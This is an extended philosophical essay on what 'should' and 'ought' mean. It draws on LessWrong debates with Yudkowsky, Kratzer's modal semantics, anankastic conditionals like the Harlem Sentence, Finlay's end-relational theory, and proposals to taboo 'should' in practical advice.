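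The commenters drew their evidence from ordinary speech. One pointed out that people say you should tip a restaurant's owner even if he serves you himself, that you should keep your elbows off the table, and that women should curtsey, all of which rely on local custom. Another distinguished three common uses of "should". Children first pick up a use close to Yudkowsky's. A second use refers to local custom, and a third, the instrumental use, refers to the best action given the agent's preferences. In the instrumental sense, someone who wants to rob a shop unrecognised should wear a mask. Another reader thought it made perfect sense to say that the Pebblesorters should avoid heaps of 1,001 stones, since 1,001 is not prime (it is 7 × 11 × 13).

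Someone defending the fixed meaning wrote that anyone with a different concept in mind "should use a different word". Another reader asked whether this meant that doing so would be morally right, or only that it would communicate better. The fixed meaning is hard to defend without using "should" in a way that it rules out.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone would say that a paperclip maximiser *should* make paperclips, when "it will make paperclips" is just as informative. One answer was that real agents make mistakes. A maximiser might set off to colonise Mars when invading the Earth first would have produced more paperclips, and we need a way to say that it chose badly. Yudkowsky replied that "should" would then be ambiguous, because it could refer to what the maximiser would do if it reasoned well within its limits, if it could think without limit, or if it also knew everything. He preferred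 to call the first "rational" and to use "would want" for what an agent would choose under improved conditions. But as a critic noted, the same ambiguity arises for human beings, including the man in the maze, and nobody concludes that "ought" doesn't apply to him.

The critics are right that English speakers don't reserve "should" and "ought" for one fixed set of values. For example, Jill ought to use a Phillips screwdriver whether or not she owns the safe. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he said that if "should" has a use unrelated to "right" and "good", people could apply that use to aliens. His claim is then only about the moral "should", so the examples from etiquette don't refute it. A person can report that Victorian women should have curtseyed and still think that the moral "should" has one fixed meaning.

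### Writing the standard on the word

Some commenters proposed attaching the standard to the word, like a subscript in mathematics. They wrote "Should(human)" and "Should(Clippy)", where Clippy is the paperclip maximiser. One commenter who often dealt with philosophers liked "ought(Kantian)" and "ought(utilitarian)". In plainer English, this gives "should by Anna's values" and "should by human values". It is then true both that Clippy should make paperclips by Clippy's values and that it should save the child by human values.

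With subscripts, Viktor's argument no longer looks valid, because the "should" in its second line has a different subscript from the "should" in its conclusion. Subscripts also distinguish the person who has to act from the person whose values set the standard, as in "by Viktor's values, Anna should have children". Comparing two people's conduct requires the same subscript for both, because judging Anna by her own values and Viktor by his applies two different standards.

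Yudkowsky could accept these sentences as long as "should by Clippy's values" only describes what Clippy values. He dislikes the suggestion that each standard is a version of morality. This is a reasonable complaint, and people who share it can write "Anna values" or "Clippy would want" without losing any meaning.

But his own convention can also mislead. One of his readers compared it to a rule about time. Suppose five years have passed on Earth since a spaceship left, but only one year on board. People on Earth could reserve "year" for what their own clocks measure, and say that the crew have counted one "ship-year". That would be true, but the crew could equally reserve "year" for what the ship's clocks measure, and there would be no basis in physics for preferring either rule. Similarly, the Pebblesorters could reserve "should" for primes and write "h-should" for what humans care about.

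### If someone changed what humans want

Suppose aliens alter every human brain so that people want nothing but paperclips. On the fixed usage, people still should not turn their children into paperclips. With subscripts, the answer depends on what "human values" refers to. If it refers to whatever humans value at the time, then by human values they should now make paperclips. If it refers to the ranking humans had before the aliens came, they should not. That ranking is an abstract object, so it doesn't change when people stop following it.

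A careful user of subscripts would therefore write "by the values humans had before the change" and reach the same verdict as Yudkowsky, whose fixed usage makes the date unnecessary. But the altered people would presumably go on saying "should", now referring to the goal of making paperclips, and they could adopt his convention too. They would then say that their ancestors had not done what they should have. Yudkowsky would say that they were using a different word that sounded the same, and they could say the same of him.

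Slower changes in values are harder to classify. On Yudkowsky's account, an argument can show us what we should have valued all along, whereas a pill only changes what we want. Suppose that after ten years at sea, Anna is no longer moved by considerations that would once have persuaded her. She may have learned something in those years, or they may have changed her as a pill would. Yudkowsky says that the computation itself determines what counts as an argument, but nobody can write the computation down, so Anna can't use it to find out which happened. Subscripts let her describe both possibilities, as "should by my values before I went to sea" and "should by my values now", but they don't help her find out either.

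### If considered values differ

A single fixed "should" is harder to defend when nobody has interfered with anyone. Suppose Viktor and Carla learned every relevant fact, heard every argument and thought for a million years. Viktor might still care more about continuing a family, and Carla more about friendship and work at sea. Would there then be one answer to whether Anna should have children?

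Yudkowsky expects a great deal of agreement among human beings, because their brains are alike and they respond to similar arguments. If three people find a pie, the idea of giving each of them a third will occur to all three. A commenter on *a less wrong singularity article* wrote that there is a human morality in about the same sense that there is a human height. Adults differ in height, but nobody is ten metres tall. Yudkowsky admired the remark but thought it might be too optimistic, and said the far more pessimistic version would compare human morality to human language. Everyone has the capacity for language, but a speaker of Finnish can't follow Korean. He took Greene to believe the pessimistic version and called this a dispute of fact, which, if he is right, no definition of "should" will settle.

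Another commenter, Alicorn, agreed with Yudkowsky about many particular actions but doubted that they were asking the same moral question, and asked whether he was making it impossible to disagree with him. He replied that he assumes by default, and as a courtesy, that other people mean what he means. That is a good way to begin a conversation, but it leaves open what "should" refers to if the assumption is false.

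The word might refer only to what all humans would agree on after reflection. Then it would probably cover the case of the child on the tracks but not Anna's. Yudkowsky can't accept a strict version of this, because he says equal shares of the pie are still fair if one of the three people is a psychopath who demands all of it. He could leave psychopaths out, and he does speak of "neurologically intact" humans, but Viktor and Carla are both intact. The word might instead refer to what Yudkowsky himself would value after reflection. Stuart Armstrong asked him whether he meant an objective standard, a shared subjective one or a single subjective one. Yudkowsky answered that adding "objective" to "morality" produces an impressive phrase without a meaning. Another participant decided that he meant a single subjective standard and was very serious about it. If that is correct, and if Viktor's considered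 values differ from Yudkowsky's, then Viktor is, strangely, in the same position as a Pebblesorter.

As a compromise, one commenter suggested that a group's "ought" covers whatever its members' own "oughts" have in common, and that the group is normally the speaker and the intended audience. This fits conversation better than a standard for the whole species, but it brings back Silk's problem about Alice, who may have no idea what Bert accepts.

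Subscripts accurately describe a situation in which Anna should have children by Viktor's considered values and should not by Carla's. But people may add them too soon. Nobody has had a million years to think, and what looks like a difference in values may come from an argument that one side hasn't heard. If Viktor and Carla start using subscripts after ten minutes, they will never find out whether they would have agreed. Until they have evidence that their considered values differ, they have a reason to keep arguing about what Anna should do, using "should" without a subscript.

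## What does "if you want this, you should do that" mean?

Ordinary English can name the standard behind a "should" without invented subscripts. People say "if Viktor wants grandchildren, he should stop lecturing Anna", or "to have grandchildren, he should stop lecturing her".

The meaning of such a sentence is surprisingly hard to explain. "If" usually introduces a condition, and once the condition holds, we can assert the rest. From "if it is raining, the road is wet" and "it is raining", we can conclude that the road is wet. But suppose a detective correctly says that if Gus wants to burn down the library, he should start in the paper store, and Gus does want to burn it down. Hardly anyone would conclude that he should start in the paper store. Either "if" or "should" has an unusual meaning here, and a theory of "should" helps us find out which.

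### Open situations and a ranking

Most linguists start from Angelika Kratzer's theory. The current version is in Kratzer (2012), *The Notional Category of Modality*, which replaces her 1991 article *Modality*. She treats "should", "must" and "may" as ways of talking about possible situations. To complete a sentence with one of these words, the context has to supply a modal base, which is a set of facts that determines which situations are open, and an ordering source, which ranks the open situations. "Anna should wait" is true if she waits in all the best open situations, and "Anna may wait" is true if she waits in at least one of them.

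Suppose Anna is in charge of the ship for the night. A deckhand has broken his leg, and a storm is coming. She has four options, and to keep things simple, each has one certain result.

| What Anna does | Hull undamaged | Deckhand in hospital tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the harbour in the dark | No | Yes |
| Waits outside until dawn | Yes | No |
| Calls a helicopter | Yes | Yes |
| Sails on through the storm | No | No |

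Fog has grounded the helicopters, so only three of these situations are possible. If we rank them only by whether the hull stays undamaged, waiting is best, so "Anna should wait until dawn" is true. If we instead rank them only by whether the deckhand reaches hospital tonight, entering the harbour is best, so the same sentence is false, even though the facts about the ship, the fog and the deckhand's leg haven't changed.

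A change in the facts can also change what Anna should do. If the fog lifts, calling a helicopter becomes an option, and she should do it if we care about both results.

While the fog lasts, entering the harbour achieves one of Anna's aims and waiting achieves the other. In Kratzer's original version, one situation ranks above another if it achieves every aim the other does and at least one more. Neither entering nor waiting ranks above the other, but both rank above sailing on. So Anna should not sail on, but it isn't true that she should enter the harbour, nor that she should wait. Finlay (2009), in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, calls this model crude because it doesn't let one aim count for more than another. If Anna thinks a leg matters more than a hull, she needs a finer ranking, such as a utility function.

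Lecture notes by Menéndez-Benito explain why we need a ranking and can't just consider situations in which everything goes as it should. If John has already broken the law, no situation that fits the facts is one in which everybody has obeyed it. A claim about all the situations in an empty set is trivially true, so without a ranking, it would be true that John should pay a fine and also that he should set fire to the courthouse. A ranking avoids this by picking out the situations in which people obey the law as well as they still can.

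### Why the "if" is not an ordinary condition

In Kratzer's theory, an "if" clause normally adds something to the facts. To evaluate "if the fog lifts, Anna should call a helicopter", we suppose that the fog lifts and look at the best of the situations that are then possible. This gives the right result here but the wrong one for an example by the linguist Kjell Johan Sæbø: "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." According to Phillips-Brown (2019), the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou named this the Harlem Sentence.

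If the A train is the only way to get to Harlem, then "If you want to go to Harlem, you should take the A train" is true, whatever your other plans are. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) describes a puzzle about such sentences, which linguists call "anankastic", from the Greek for necessity. Suppose you are in Manhattan and plan to spend the afternoon with a friend in Brooklyn, but you also want to go to Harlem. The best situations in which you have that wish, ranked by what matters most to you, may still be ones in which you go to Brooklyn and don't take the A train to Harlem. If "should" describes what you do in those situations, the sentence is false. To make it true, we seem to need the situations in which you go to Harlem, but the "if" clause gives us only the ones in which you want to.

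The words of the "if" clause don't settle how to read it. Von Fintel and Iatridou (2006), in *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*, show this with a pair of sentences from the philosopher R. M. Hare:

- If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter.
- If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor.

Asking the waiter is a way to get the sugar, but seeing a doctor is not. In the sentence about the doctor, the wish for sugary soup is a symptom. The "if" clause does introduce an ordinary condition there, so someone who has the wish really should see a doctor.

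Sæbø's own analysis, which von Stechow, Krasikova and Penka discuss in *Anankastic Conditionals Again*, uses Kratzer's theory but has the "if" clause change the ranking, by adding your wish to go to Harlem to the aims by which we rank the situations. This leads to the same difficulty Anna had in the fog. If going to Brooklyn is already one of those aims and you can't do both, neither trip ranks above the other, so on this analysis it isn't true that you have to take the A train.

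We could instead remove every other aim and rank the situations only by whether you get to Harlem. This gives the right answer, but Finlay reports an objection from von Stechow and colleagues that the ranking is then unnecessary, because adding "you go to Harlem" to the facts would give the same result.

A third group of solutions puts a second, silent "must" into the sentence. Phillips-Brown explains that the "if" clause then applies to this silent word, so the sentence means roughly that in every situation that fits what we know and in which you want to go to Harlem, your goals in that situation require the A train. Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer defend a version of this in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* (2016). They add that "want" can mean an effective preference, and that nobody can have effective preferences for two things she believes she can't have together. If you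 want to go to Harlem in this sense, you have given up on Brooklyn. Phillips-Brown replies in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery* that this relies on one special reading of "want" and doesn't solve the problem of conflicting goals in general. He thinks the earlier solutions fail too.

Linguists largely agree that the Harlem Sentence tells the listener how to get to Harlem, though they still disagree about how its words combine.

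### Finlay's theory

The philosopher Stephen Finlay thinks it was a mistake to bring in a ranking of situations. He begins with "must", discussing the sentence "If Rachel is going to avoid checkmate, she must move her rook" in *Normativity, Necessity and Tense*. He takes it to mean that Rachel moves her rook in every open situation in which she avoids checkmate. "If Rachel wants to avoid checkmate" is a less direct way of saying the same thing. This reading doesn't require us to call any situation better than another.

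An obvious objection is that the same analysis also covers conditionals that aren't advice. "If Rachel avoids checkmate, then two plus two must equal four" is true on this analysis but no use to Rachel, and "If Rachel avoided checkmate, she must have moved her rook" is an inference about what happened. Finlay answers that tense makes the difference. In advice, the action comes before the end, and "is going to" places the end in the future from the time when she has to act. He points out that a change of tense alone can change which kind of necessity a sentence expresses. "Richard III had to slay his nephews" is about a necessity that the king faced, while "Richard III has to have slain his nephews" is a historian's conclusion.

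"Ought" is weaker than "must", and Finlay explains it with probability. In the formulas below, C stands for the circumstances, p for what ought to happen, R for the relevant alternatives and e for an end. P(p | C) is the probability of p given C.

- It ought to be that p (predictive): P(p | C) > P(r | C), for every r in R.
- In order that e, it ought to be that p (instrumental): P(p | C and e) > P(r | C and e), for every r in R.

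The first formula fits "the train ought to be here by now", because the train is more likely to have arrived than to be late. The second adds only the assumption that the end comes about. An end can be any possible outcome, whether or not anyone wants it.

In an example from Finlay, door A leads to certain death, door B to a 0.7 chance of death, and door C to a 0.5 chance. If 100 people go through each door, nobody survives door A, 30 survive door B and 50 survive door C. Most of the survivors went through door C, so in order to live you ought to choose it. You don't have to, because some survivors chose door B. If somebody bricks up door B, every survivor will have come through door C, and then you must choose it. Kratzer's original theory can't distinguish "ought" from "must" here, because it makes both depend on what happens in all the best situations. Linguists have proposed repairs,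 including one by von Fintel and Iatridou that gives "ought" a second ranking of situations.

### When the agent usually picks the worse means

The instrumental formula seems backwards. We want to know how likely each action is to achieve the end, but the formula calculates the probability of each action given that the end has been achieved, and these two probabilities can differ.

Tom has an early flight. If he sets an alarm, his chance of catching it is 0.9, and if he relies on his brother to ring him, it is 0.6. But Tom hates alarms and sets one only 10% of the time. Over 100 such mornings:

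- He sets an alarm on 10 and catches his flight on 9 of them.
- He relies on his brother on 90 and catches his flight on 54 of them.

Tom catches 63 flights, 54 of them on mornings when his brother rang. Given that he catches his flight, the probability that he relied on his brother is 54/63, or about 0.86. So by the formula, he ought to rely on his brother in order to catch the flight, although the alarm is clearly the better means.

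Finlay's answer is to leave the agent's habits and inclinations out of the circumstances, C, because someone advising Tom wants to know what would work, whatever Tom usually does. Finlay also gives each option the same initial probability, and calls this symmetry of choice. Tom now sets an alarm on 50 of the 100 mornings and catches 45 flights, and relies on his brother on the other 50 and catches 30. If he catches his flight, the probability that he set an alarm is 45/75, or 0.6, and the probability that he relied on his brother is 0.4.

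These two probabilities are in the same ratio as the original chances of success, 0.9 and 0.6. This is because, by Bayes' theorem, the probability of an action given success is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by its chance of success. If the initial probabilities are equal, only the chances of success matter, so the most likely action given success is always the most effective one.

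Tom's habits still matter when someone makes a prediction. On the evening before a flight, his sister might look at the clock and say, "About now, he ought to be asking our brother." She can also think he ought to set an alarm. According to Finlay, "ought" has the same meaning in both cases, but her prediction takes account of his habits and her advice doesn't. He adds that Kratzer's theory needs a similar rule. Without one, the theory might imply that Tom has to rely on his brother just because he could never bring himself to do anything else.

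Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, found a case that symmetry of choice doesn't cover. Some actions work very well if you manage to perform them, but almost every attempt fails. Suppose a footballer can shoot directly from the halfway line or pass to a teammate. Only one in twenty of her attempted long shots gets past the defenders, but those that do go in 95% of the time. The pass always arrives and leads to a goal half the time. If she tries each option equally often, about nine goals in ten will come from passes. But the formula compares passing with getting a long shot past the defenders, and the long shot is then more likely to lead to a goal.

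Finlay responded by changing the assumption so that the options have to be equally likely to be performed, and it no longer matters how often the agent tries them. Evers notes that "You ought to win the lottery" now awkwardly requires us to suppose that winning is as likely as not winning, which is false. He doesn't think this refutes the theory, because we may regard the sentence as false and say instead that you ought to try to win. He suggests that "Everybody ought to win the lottery some time" is a colourful way of saying that everybody ought to have some good luck. Luckless Larry's friends, in Schroeder's example, may mean the same.

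After these repairs, the formula always picks out the action that makes the end likeliest, so one might ask why Finlay doesn't simply define "ought" that way. Evers gives two reasons. First, Finlay's use of the probability of the action given the end explains why what you must do is also something you ought to do, and what you ought to do is something you may do. If every situation in which the end comes about includes the action, the action has a probability of 1 given the end, and no alternative can match that. Second, it keeps "ought" close to its use in predictions. Evers still finds it odd to think that advice is about the probability of an action, and he points out that two claims can be true in exactly the same cases and still differ in meaning. The objection seems right, though the formula does give correct verdicts about means to a single end. It does so only because of assumptions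 about C that an adviser would be surprised to learn she was making.

Real advice also rarely concerns just one end. Sleeping on the airport floor might be Tom's surest way to catch his flight, but few people would tell him that he ought to do it. Finlay replies that they also care about his comfort. They may mean that he ought to set an alarm in order to catch his flight after a decent night's sleep, or they may not count the airport floor among the alternatives. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because whenever the formula gives a strange result, its defender can look for an unstated end or drop an option.

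### Leaving the end unspoken

Finlay applies the same formula to moral claims. When someone says that people ought not to torture prisoners, the speaker leaves the end unstated. It might be that innocent people do not suffer or, in other cases, that people live up to a principle, such as never treating anyone merely as a means. The formula also fits claims about rules. Foot's club secretary could mean what members ought to do in order to comply with the rules, which can be true even if nobody wants to comply.

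Finlay thinks a moral claim reports how to bring something about, so he has to explain why it seems to do more than that. Gregory (2015), reviewing Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues*, illustrates the answer with a man kicking a photocopier. A bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, this means only that the machine scans if the user has logged in, but everyone can tell that the bystander is recommending that he log in. Finlay thinks people use moral claims in the same way, to recommend an action by saying how to bring something about.

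Speakers normally leave a goal unstated only when everyone present shares it. If Viktor tells Anna that she ought to have children, he talks as if they both wanted what children would bring, although he knows she doesn't. Anna can see that he knows this, so she takes him to be pressing her to care, much as a child understands "we don't throw food in this house" when there is food all over the floor. On this account, Viktor may be saying something true, that having children is the way to give him grandchildren, but the remark puts pressure on Anna because he leaves that goal unstated.

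Some moral claims are about things that people value for their own sake, so there is no further goal to put after "if". Finlay takes "for its own sake" literally to mean that something is good for bringing itself about, which makes everything good for its own sake. Gregory calls this unexpected, to say the least. Finlay's defence is that people don't bother to assert trivial truths unless they have some other purpose, which in this case is to get others to change their goals. He also notes that nobody calls something "bad for its own sake", which his theory predicts because nothing is bad for bringing itself about.

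Gregory admires the book but raises a serious objection. Finlay's explanation is about what people do to each other by talking, but much moral thinking is silent. If a woman thinks hard about how she ought to live and changes her mind, we expect her to behave differently afterwards, even if she never tells anyone. Finlay replies that some conversational tricks have counterparts in thought, since people can think sarcastically, and that some of the problems he deals with, such as disagreement, don't arise for thought. Gregory doubts this is enough. It also seems unlikely that the woman puts pressure on herself by leaving out a phrase.

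Evers has a different objection, about reasons. It seems that Tom ought to set an alarm if and only if there is more reason for him to set it than not to. In Finlay's theory, a reason for an action is a fact that explains why the action makes some end likelier. A pool player has a reason to chalk her cue if she wants to pocket the ball, because chalk keeps the tip from slipping. A natural way to measure the strength of a reason is by how much it raises the probability of the end. But when someone has to choose between keeping a promise and helping a stranger, the reasons come from different ends, and the two probabilities are hard to compare. Evers concludes that this account of weight can't explain the link between "ought" and the balance of reasons, though he offers this as a challenge for Finlay to meet and still considers the theory a strong contender.

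### Wanting a terrible end

In philosophy, detachment means inferring the second half of a conditional from the conditional and its first half. It fails in the case of Gus and the library. Dunaway and Silk, in *Whither Anankastics?*, describe the general pattern, in which people accept a conditional and its "if" clause but resist concluding the plain "ought". People are right to resist, because if detachment worked here, Gus could make it true that he should set a fire just by wanting to burn something down.

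The detective was surely right about where such a fire would start, and she may need to say so to guard the right room. One could object that a person ought to take the means to an end only if he ought to have the end. That rule avoids implying that anyone ought to burn the library, but it would also make the detective's statement wrong.

John Broome applies the "ought" to the whole conditional, which philosophers call giving it wide scope. On his reading, Gus ought to make sure that, if he intends the end, he takes the means. The usual reading is "if Gus intends the end, then he ought to take the means," which applies the "ought" only to taking the means. On Broome's reading, Gus can comply either by starting the fire in the paper store or by giving up the plan, so it doesn't follow that he ought to start the fire.

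This explains what is wrong with a man who is set on a goal, knows what it requires, and does nothing about it. His inaction conflicts with his goal, and the requirement leaves open whether he should act or give up the goal. Critics think it leaves too much open. Schroeder noticed that Gus could also comply by ceasing to believe he needs to start in the paper store, and talking oneself out of a true belief doesn't seem a good way to become rational.

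Finlay also argues that detachment is possible again if something rules out the other ways of complying. Suppose Gus is so obsessed that he can't give up his intention or his belief about the means. He can then comply only by starting the fire in the paper store, so it seems to follow that he ought to start it there. A defender of Broome can reject the rule behind this inference, that if someone ought to do one of two things and can't do the first, they ought to do the second. But that rule is useful elsewhere. If a man ought to repay a loan in cash or by cheque and has no cheques, he ought to pay in cash.

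Finlay's own answer is that detachment fails because the "if" clause supplies part of the meaning of what follows. He illustrates this with Jorja, a girl who is thinking of pretending to be ill to get out of school. Both of these may be true:

- If Jorja feigns illness, she might skip school.
- If her parents are wise to her tricks, she cannot possibly skip school.

Suppose she does feign illness and her parents know she is pretending. If we could detach the second halves, it would follow both that she might skip school and that she cannot possibly do so. Nobody concludes this, because "might" means "might, considering only that she feigns illness", and we now know more than that. Likewise, when the detective says that Gus should start in the paper store, she means that of the fires that would bring the library down, more would start there than in any other room. This is a fact about the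 building, so it holds whether or not Gus wants to burn it. It can't conflict with the claim that he should leave the library alone, because that claim is relative to a different end.

According to Finlay, the clause "if you want this" only explains why the speaker brings up what you should do. He compares it to the "if" clause in "if you want biscuits, there are some on the table." The biscuits are there whether or not you want them.

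Finlay's answer works better for the Harlem Sentence, and Broome's for the man at odds with himself. Jorja intends to skip school and pretends to be tired, wrongly believing that this will work when only pretending to be ill would. Her action doesn't conflict with her intention, yet a friend can truly tell her that if she wants to skip school, she should pretend to be ill. People mostly say such things to someone who doesn't know how to get what they want. So a stranger on the platform who tells you to take the A train is not expressing Broome's principle.

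### Is taking the means an unconditional norm?

Many philosophers who follow Hume believe that what a person ought to do always depends on what that person wants. They usually also accept that people ought to take the means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard and others think the second claim undermines the first. The norm of taking the means to one's ends is supposed to apply whatever a person wants, so it can't come from any particular want. A general desire to take the means to one's ends wouldn't explain it either, since the norm would still apply to someone who lacked that desire. On this argument, there is at least one norm of reason that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and people who accept it have no principled ground for denying that morality might be another.

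Finlay replies in *Against All Reason?* that there is no such norm. He holds that a command of reason must be possible to disobey, and that it must be plainly reasonable to expect people to obey it. He then looks for a version of the norm that meets both conditions.

The norm "Take the means to whatever you desire" is easy to disobey but unreasonable. A man may long for world peace and believe that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. He is not rationally required either to start killing or to stop longing for peace. So the norm should be about what people intend, and it must also allow them to change their minds. Someone who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, and finds that he could only get one by stealing it, can reasonably give up the idea. Finlay concludes roughly that if you intend an end and believe that some action is necessary for it, you ought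 either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

He agrees that this is entirely reasonable, but objects that nobody can disobey it, because to intend an end is to intend to do what it takes. Suppose you want to cross a dark room without treading on the kitten, and you believe that the only way to see it is to turn on the light. As long as you really intend to see the kitten, you also intend to turn on the light. You may know that the light will startle the fish, but you don't intend to startle it, because that doesn't help you see the kitten. If you don't intend to turn on the light, you no longer intend to see the kitten, or you have forgotten that you need the light to see it. So the supposed norm merely describes what it is to intend something.

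Korsgaard's side gives examples of people who seem to disobey. A woman resolves to conquer her fear of roller coasters, but when her turn comes she walks away in terror. A smoker who is determined to quit lights another cigarette. Finlay answers that when the woman turns away, she no longer intends to ride, even if she still wishes she could. The smoker can have this cigarette and give up tomorrow, so refusing it isn't necessary to his end. If he had resolved never to smoke again from that minute, Finlay says he can't imagine the smoker lighting up while still intending to keep the resolution.

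Korsgaard's deeper argument is about what it takes to have a will over time. She thinks that willing an end means committing yourself to pursuing it later, when you may be tempted not to. If you gave in every time, there would be only a succession of desires, with no "you" that ever chose anything. Finlay objects that past resolutions don't bind people like this. A man who vowed as a boy never to make his children eat vegetables, and who never formally took it back, isn't irrational when he tells his daughter to finish hers. Korsgaard can reply that people may change their minds sometimes, but not constantly. But then her argument is about someone who always gives in, and it doesn't show that the woman at the roller coaster broke any rule by giving in once.

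Finlay's reply is convincing for means the agent believes are strictly necessary. It is weaker when there are several ways to reach an end. Tom can intend to catch his flight, know that an alarm is the better means, have no real objection to using one tonight, and still rely on his brother to wake him. He then seems to fail to act as he should by his own standards, without having abandoned his end. Finlay admits in a footnote that his opponents might escape his argument this way. He believes he could extend it to show that such behaviour is also impossible, but the behaviour is probably familiar to most people.

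If the example is sound, there may be a norm that doesn't depend on what Tom wants. It would still fall short of morality because it doesn't specify which ends to have, so Gus can comply with it perfectly by planning his fire well.

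## How is a "should" claim restated as a claim about following a procedure?

Finlay and his critics try to explain what people already mean by "should". Someone who only wants to avoid a misunderstanding can leave that unsettled, stop using the word, and say what would happen instead. A restatement of this kind has two parts:

- In circumstances C, an agent that follows procedure D will probably bring about outcome O.
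- By standard G, O ranks above what the alternatives would bring about.

The first part is a prediction, which people can check whether or not they care about O. The second is a ranking, which also requires a prediction for each alternative. For the traveller choosing between two trains, "You should take the slow train" becomes the prediction "While the company cancels half its express trains, a traveller who takes the slow train will arrive late, and one who takes the express has an even chance of not arriving at all." The ranking uses the numbers he gave the outcomes, by which a certain 6 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. If he is going to a wedding, he can accept the same prediction and change those numbers.

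The template also fits claims about rules, if O is that the agent follows the rule. "The train should be here by now" is already a prediction, so it doesn't need the template.

### Advice about charity

Suppose Anna tells Carla, "You should give money to charity." To restate this, Anna has to know which standard she is using, and she may not. Foot's test can help: Anna asks herself what would make her take the advice back. She would take it back if the charity spent everything on dinners for its trustees, so she cares about what the money does. She would still give the advice if she learned that Carla has little interest in strangers, so she isn't judging by Carla's present goals. After a few more questions like these, Anna decides that her goal is for fewer children to catch malaria, wherever they live.

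Next she has to name a procedure. "Give money to charity" leaves open how much to give, when, and to whom. Anna thinks of two possibilities:

- At the end of each month, send a tenth of your pay to a charity that hands out mosquito nets.
- Set up a standing order that sends the same charity a twentieth of your pay.

Someone who follows the first procedure exactly gives twice as much. But suppose 100 sailors who each earn $30,000 a year adopt the first procedure, and only 40 are still giving in the second year. Another 100 set up the standing order, and 90 leave it running. In the second year, the first group gives 40 × $3,000 = $120,000, and the second gives 90 × $1,500 = $135,000. So the better procedure depends on whether "an agent that follows D" means someone who carries out D perfectly or someone who adopts D and then behaves as people usually do. Evers's footballer had the same problem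 with her long shots, which were excellent, but only when they got past the defenders. Carla can adopt a procedure but can't be sure she will keep to it, so Anna recommends the standing order.

The claim also has to make clear who the agent is. *EA should taboo "EA should"* (2022), a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, is about sentences such as "EA should have an agency for personal assistants". A movement can't start an agency, so no reader thinks the sentence is addressed to them. Naming a person or a fund instead makes the claim easier to check, and the writer may find that grantmakers already pay for assistants. However, most of the post's suggested replacements still contain "should", so they make the agent clear but leave the standard unstated.

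Suppose the charity prevents one case of malaria for every $50 it receives. Anna can now predict that if Carla sets up the standing order while she has steady work and the charity still has villages to reach, there will probably be about 30 fewer cases a year. The claim has to include these circumstances, because once every village has nets, another $1,500 would prevent very little malaria. People sometimes disagree about which circumstances to include, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

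Ranking the outcomes is a separate step. Thirty fewer cases of malaria rank above the two weeks in Greece that Carla would otherwise buy, under a standard that counts a stranger's child as much as a friend's. But Greece may rank higher under Carla's present goals. She might also doubt the figure of $50. If she had only answered "I don't think I should", Anna couldn't have told whether Carla ranked Greece higher or doubted the figure.

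Finally, Anna has to check that she hasn't reintroduced any normative words. In her first draft, she wrote that Carla would be giving "money she can afford" to "an effective charity". "Effective" leaves out what the charity is effective at, so Anna replaces it with the number of cases per $50. "Can afford" means that Carla could pay without giving up anything she ought to keep, so Anna writes that Carla would still be able to pay her rent. People often reintroduce "rational", "optimal" and "healthy" in the same way. "Optimal" is acceptable if it means "highest on this list of numbers" and the speaker says where the numbers come from.

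### Asking what the speaker means

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) recommends clarifying what people mean by their moral words before answering moral questions. He compares such questions to the riddle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. Once people say which they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. Muehlhauser imagines an "austere metaethicist" who treats moral words the same way. When people ask her what is right, she asks what they mean by "right" and then answers the resulting factual question.

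In one of Muehlhauser's imaginary dialogues, the theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and explains that by "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". The metaethicist replies that there are no gods, so his definition doesn't connect to reality. She and Craig disagree about whether God exists, but they may not disagree about charities. If Craig had meant "tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures", the definition Muehlhauser assigns to the neuroscientist Sam Harris, she would have looked for evidence about what charities do.

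Muehlhauser restates advice as a prediction about whether an action will fulfil a desire. Suppose someone says that if you want to be thinner, you should eat fewer calories than your body uses. He translates this as the claim that doing so will fulfil your desire, or at least make that more likely. Advice about how Gus could burn down the library can be restated the same way, as "If Gus starts the fire in the paper store, the library will probably burn down." This sentence is true and useful to the detective, and it clearly doesn't encourage Gus to start the fire.

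One commenter on the post objected that Muehlhauser's definitions reintroduce morality. Harris's definition contains "well-being", and the one attributed to Peter Railton contains "non-moral goodness", and people argue about these terms almost as much as about "moral". The commenter wanted somebody to fully restate one difficult question. He also pointed out that the law is full of phrases like "good cause" and "unconscionable contract", which would be very hard to replace and which lawmakers keep loose partly to prevent loopholes. Muehlhauser answered that he had kept the examples short, and that his metaethicist explicitly assumes both speakers understand "well-being" the same way.

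The objection is right about the examples, but a restatement doesn't always have to define every term. Anna and Carla can agree on how to count cases of malaria without defining well-being. They would need to define it if Carla suggested giving the money to an opera house, because they would then have to compare illness with music.

Some people can't say what they mean. In the post, a woman called Alex asks how to do what is right but isn't sure what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist has no answer for her. An "empathic" one would help her find out which processes in her brain produced the question, and use that to answer it. Muehlhauser admits that nobody yet knows how to do this in detail. He also suspects that the definitions people offer for "ought" never match what they had in mind. If he is right, Anna has replaced her original claim rather than translated it when she settles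 on malaria as her standard. She can still use the new claim, and if it leads to advice she finds appalling, she has learned that the standard she named was incomplete.

### Moral judgements inside predictions

John Wentworth (2021), in *Exercise: Taboo "Should"*, restates "should" claims to make better predictions. To taboo a word is to say what you meant without using it. Wentworth believes people's moral views affect how they expect food to affect their bodies. For example, he thinks they expect fair-trade products and local vegetables to be less fattening, although the farmer's income has no effect on the calories. He admits he may be picking convenient cases.

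He suggests noticing words like "should", "good" and "bad" in one's own thinking and replacing them with "I like X", "X is useful for Y" or "X has consequence Z". If he catches himself eating vegetables because they are "good for me", he asks what they actually do. He may find he knows only that his doctor expects him to have fewer health problems if he eats them. He then realizes that he doesn't understand how vegetables have this effect, which the word "good" had hidden.

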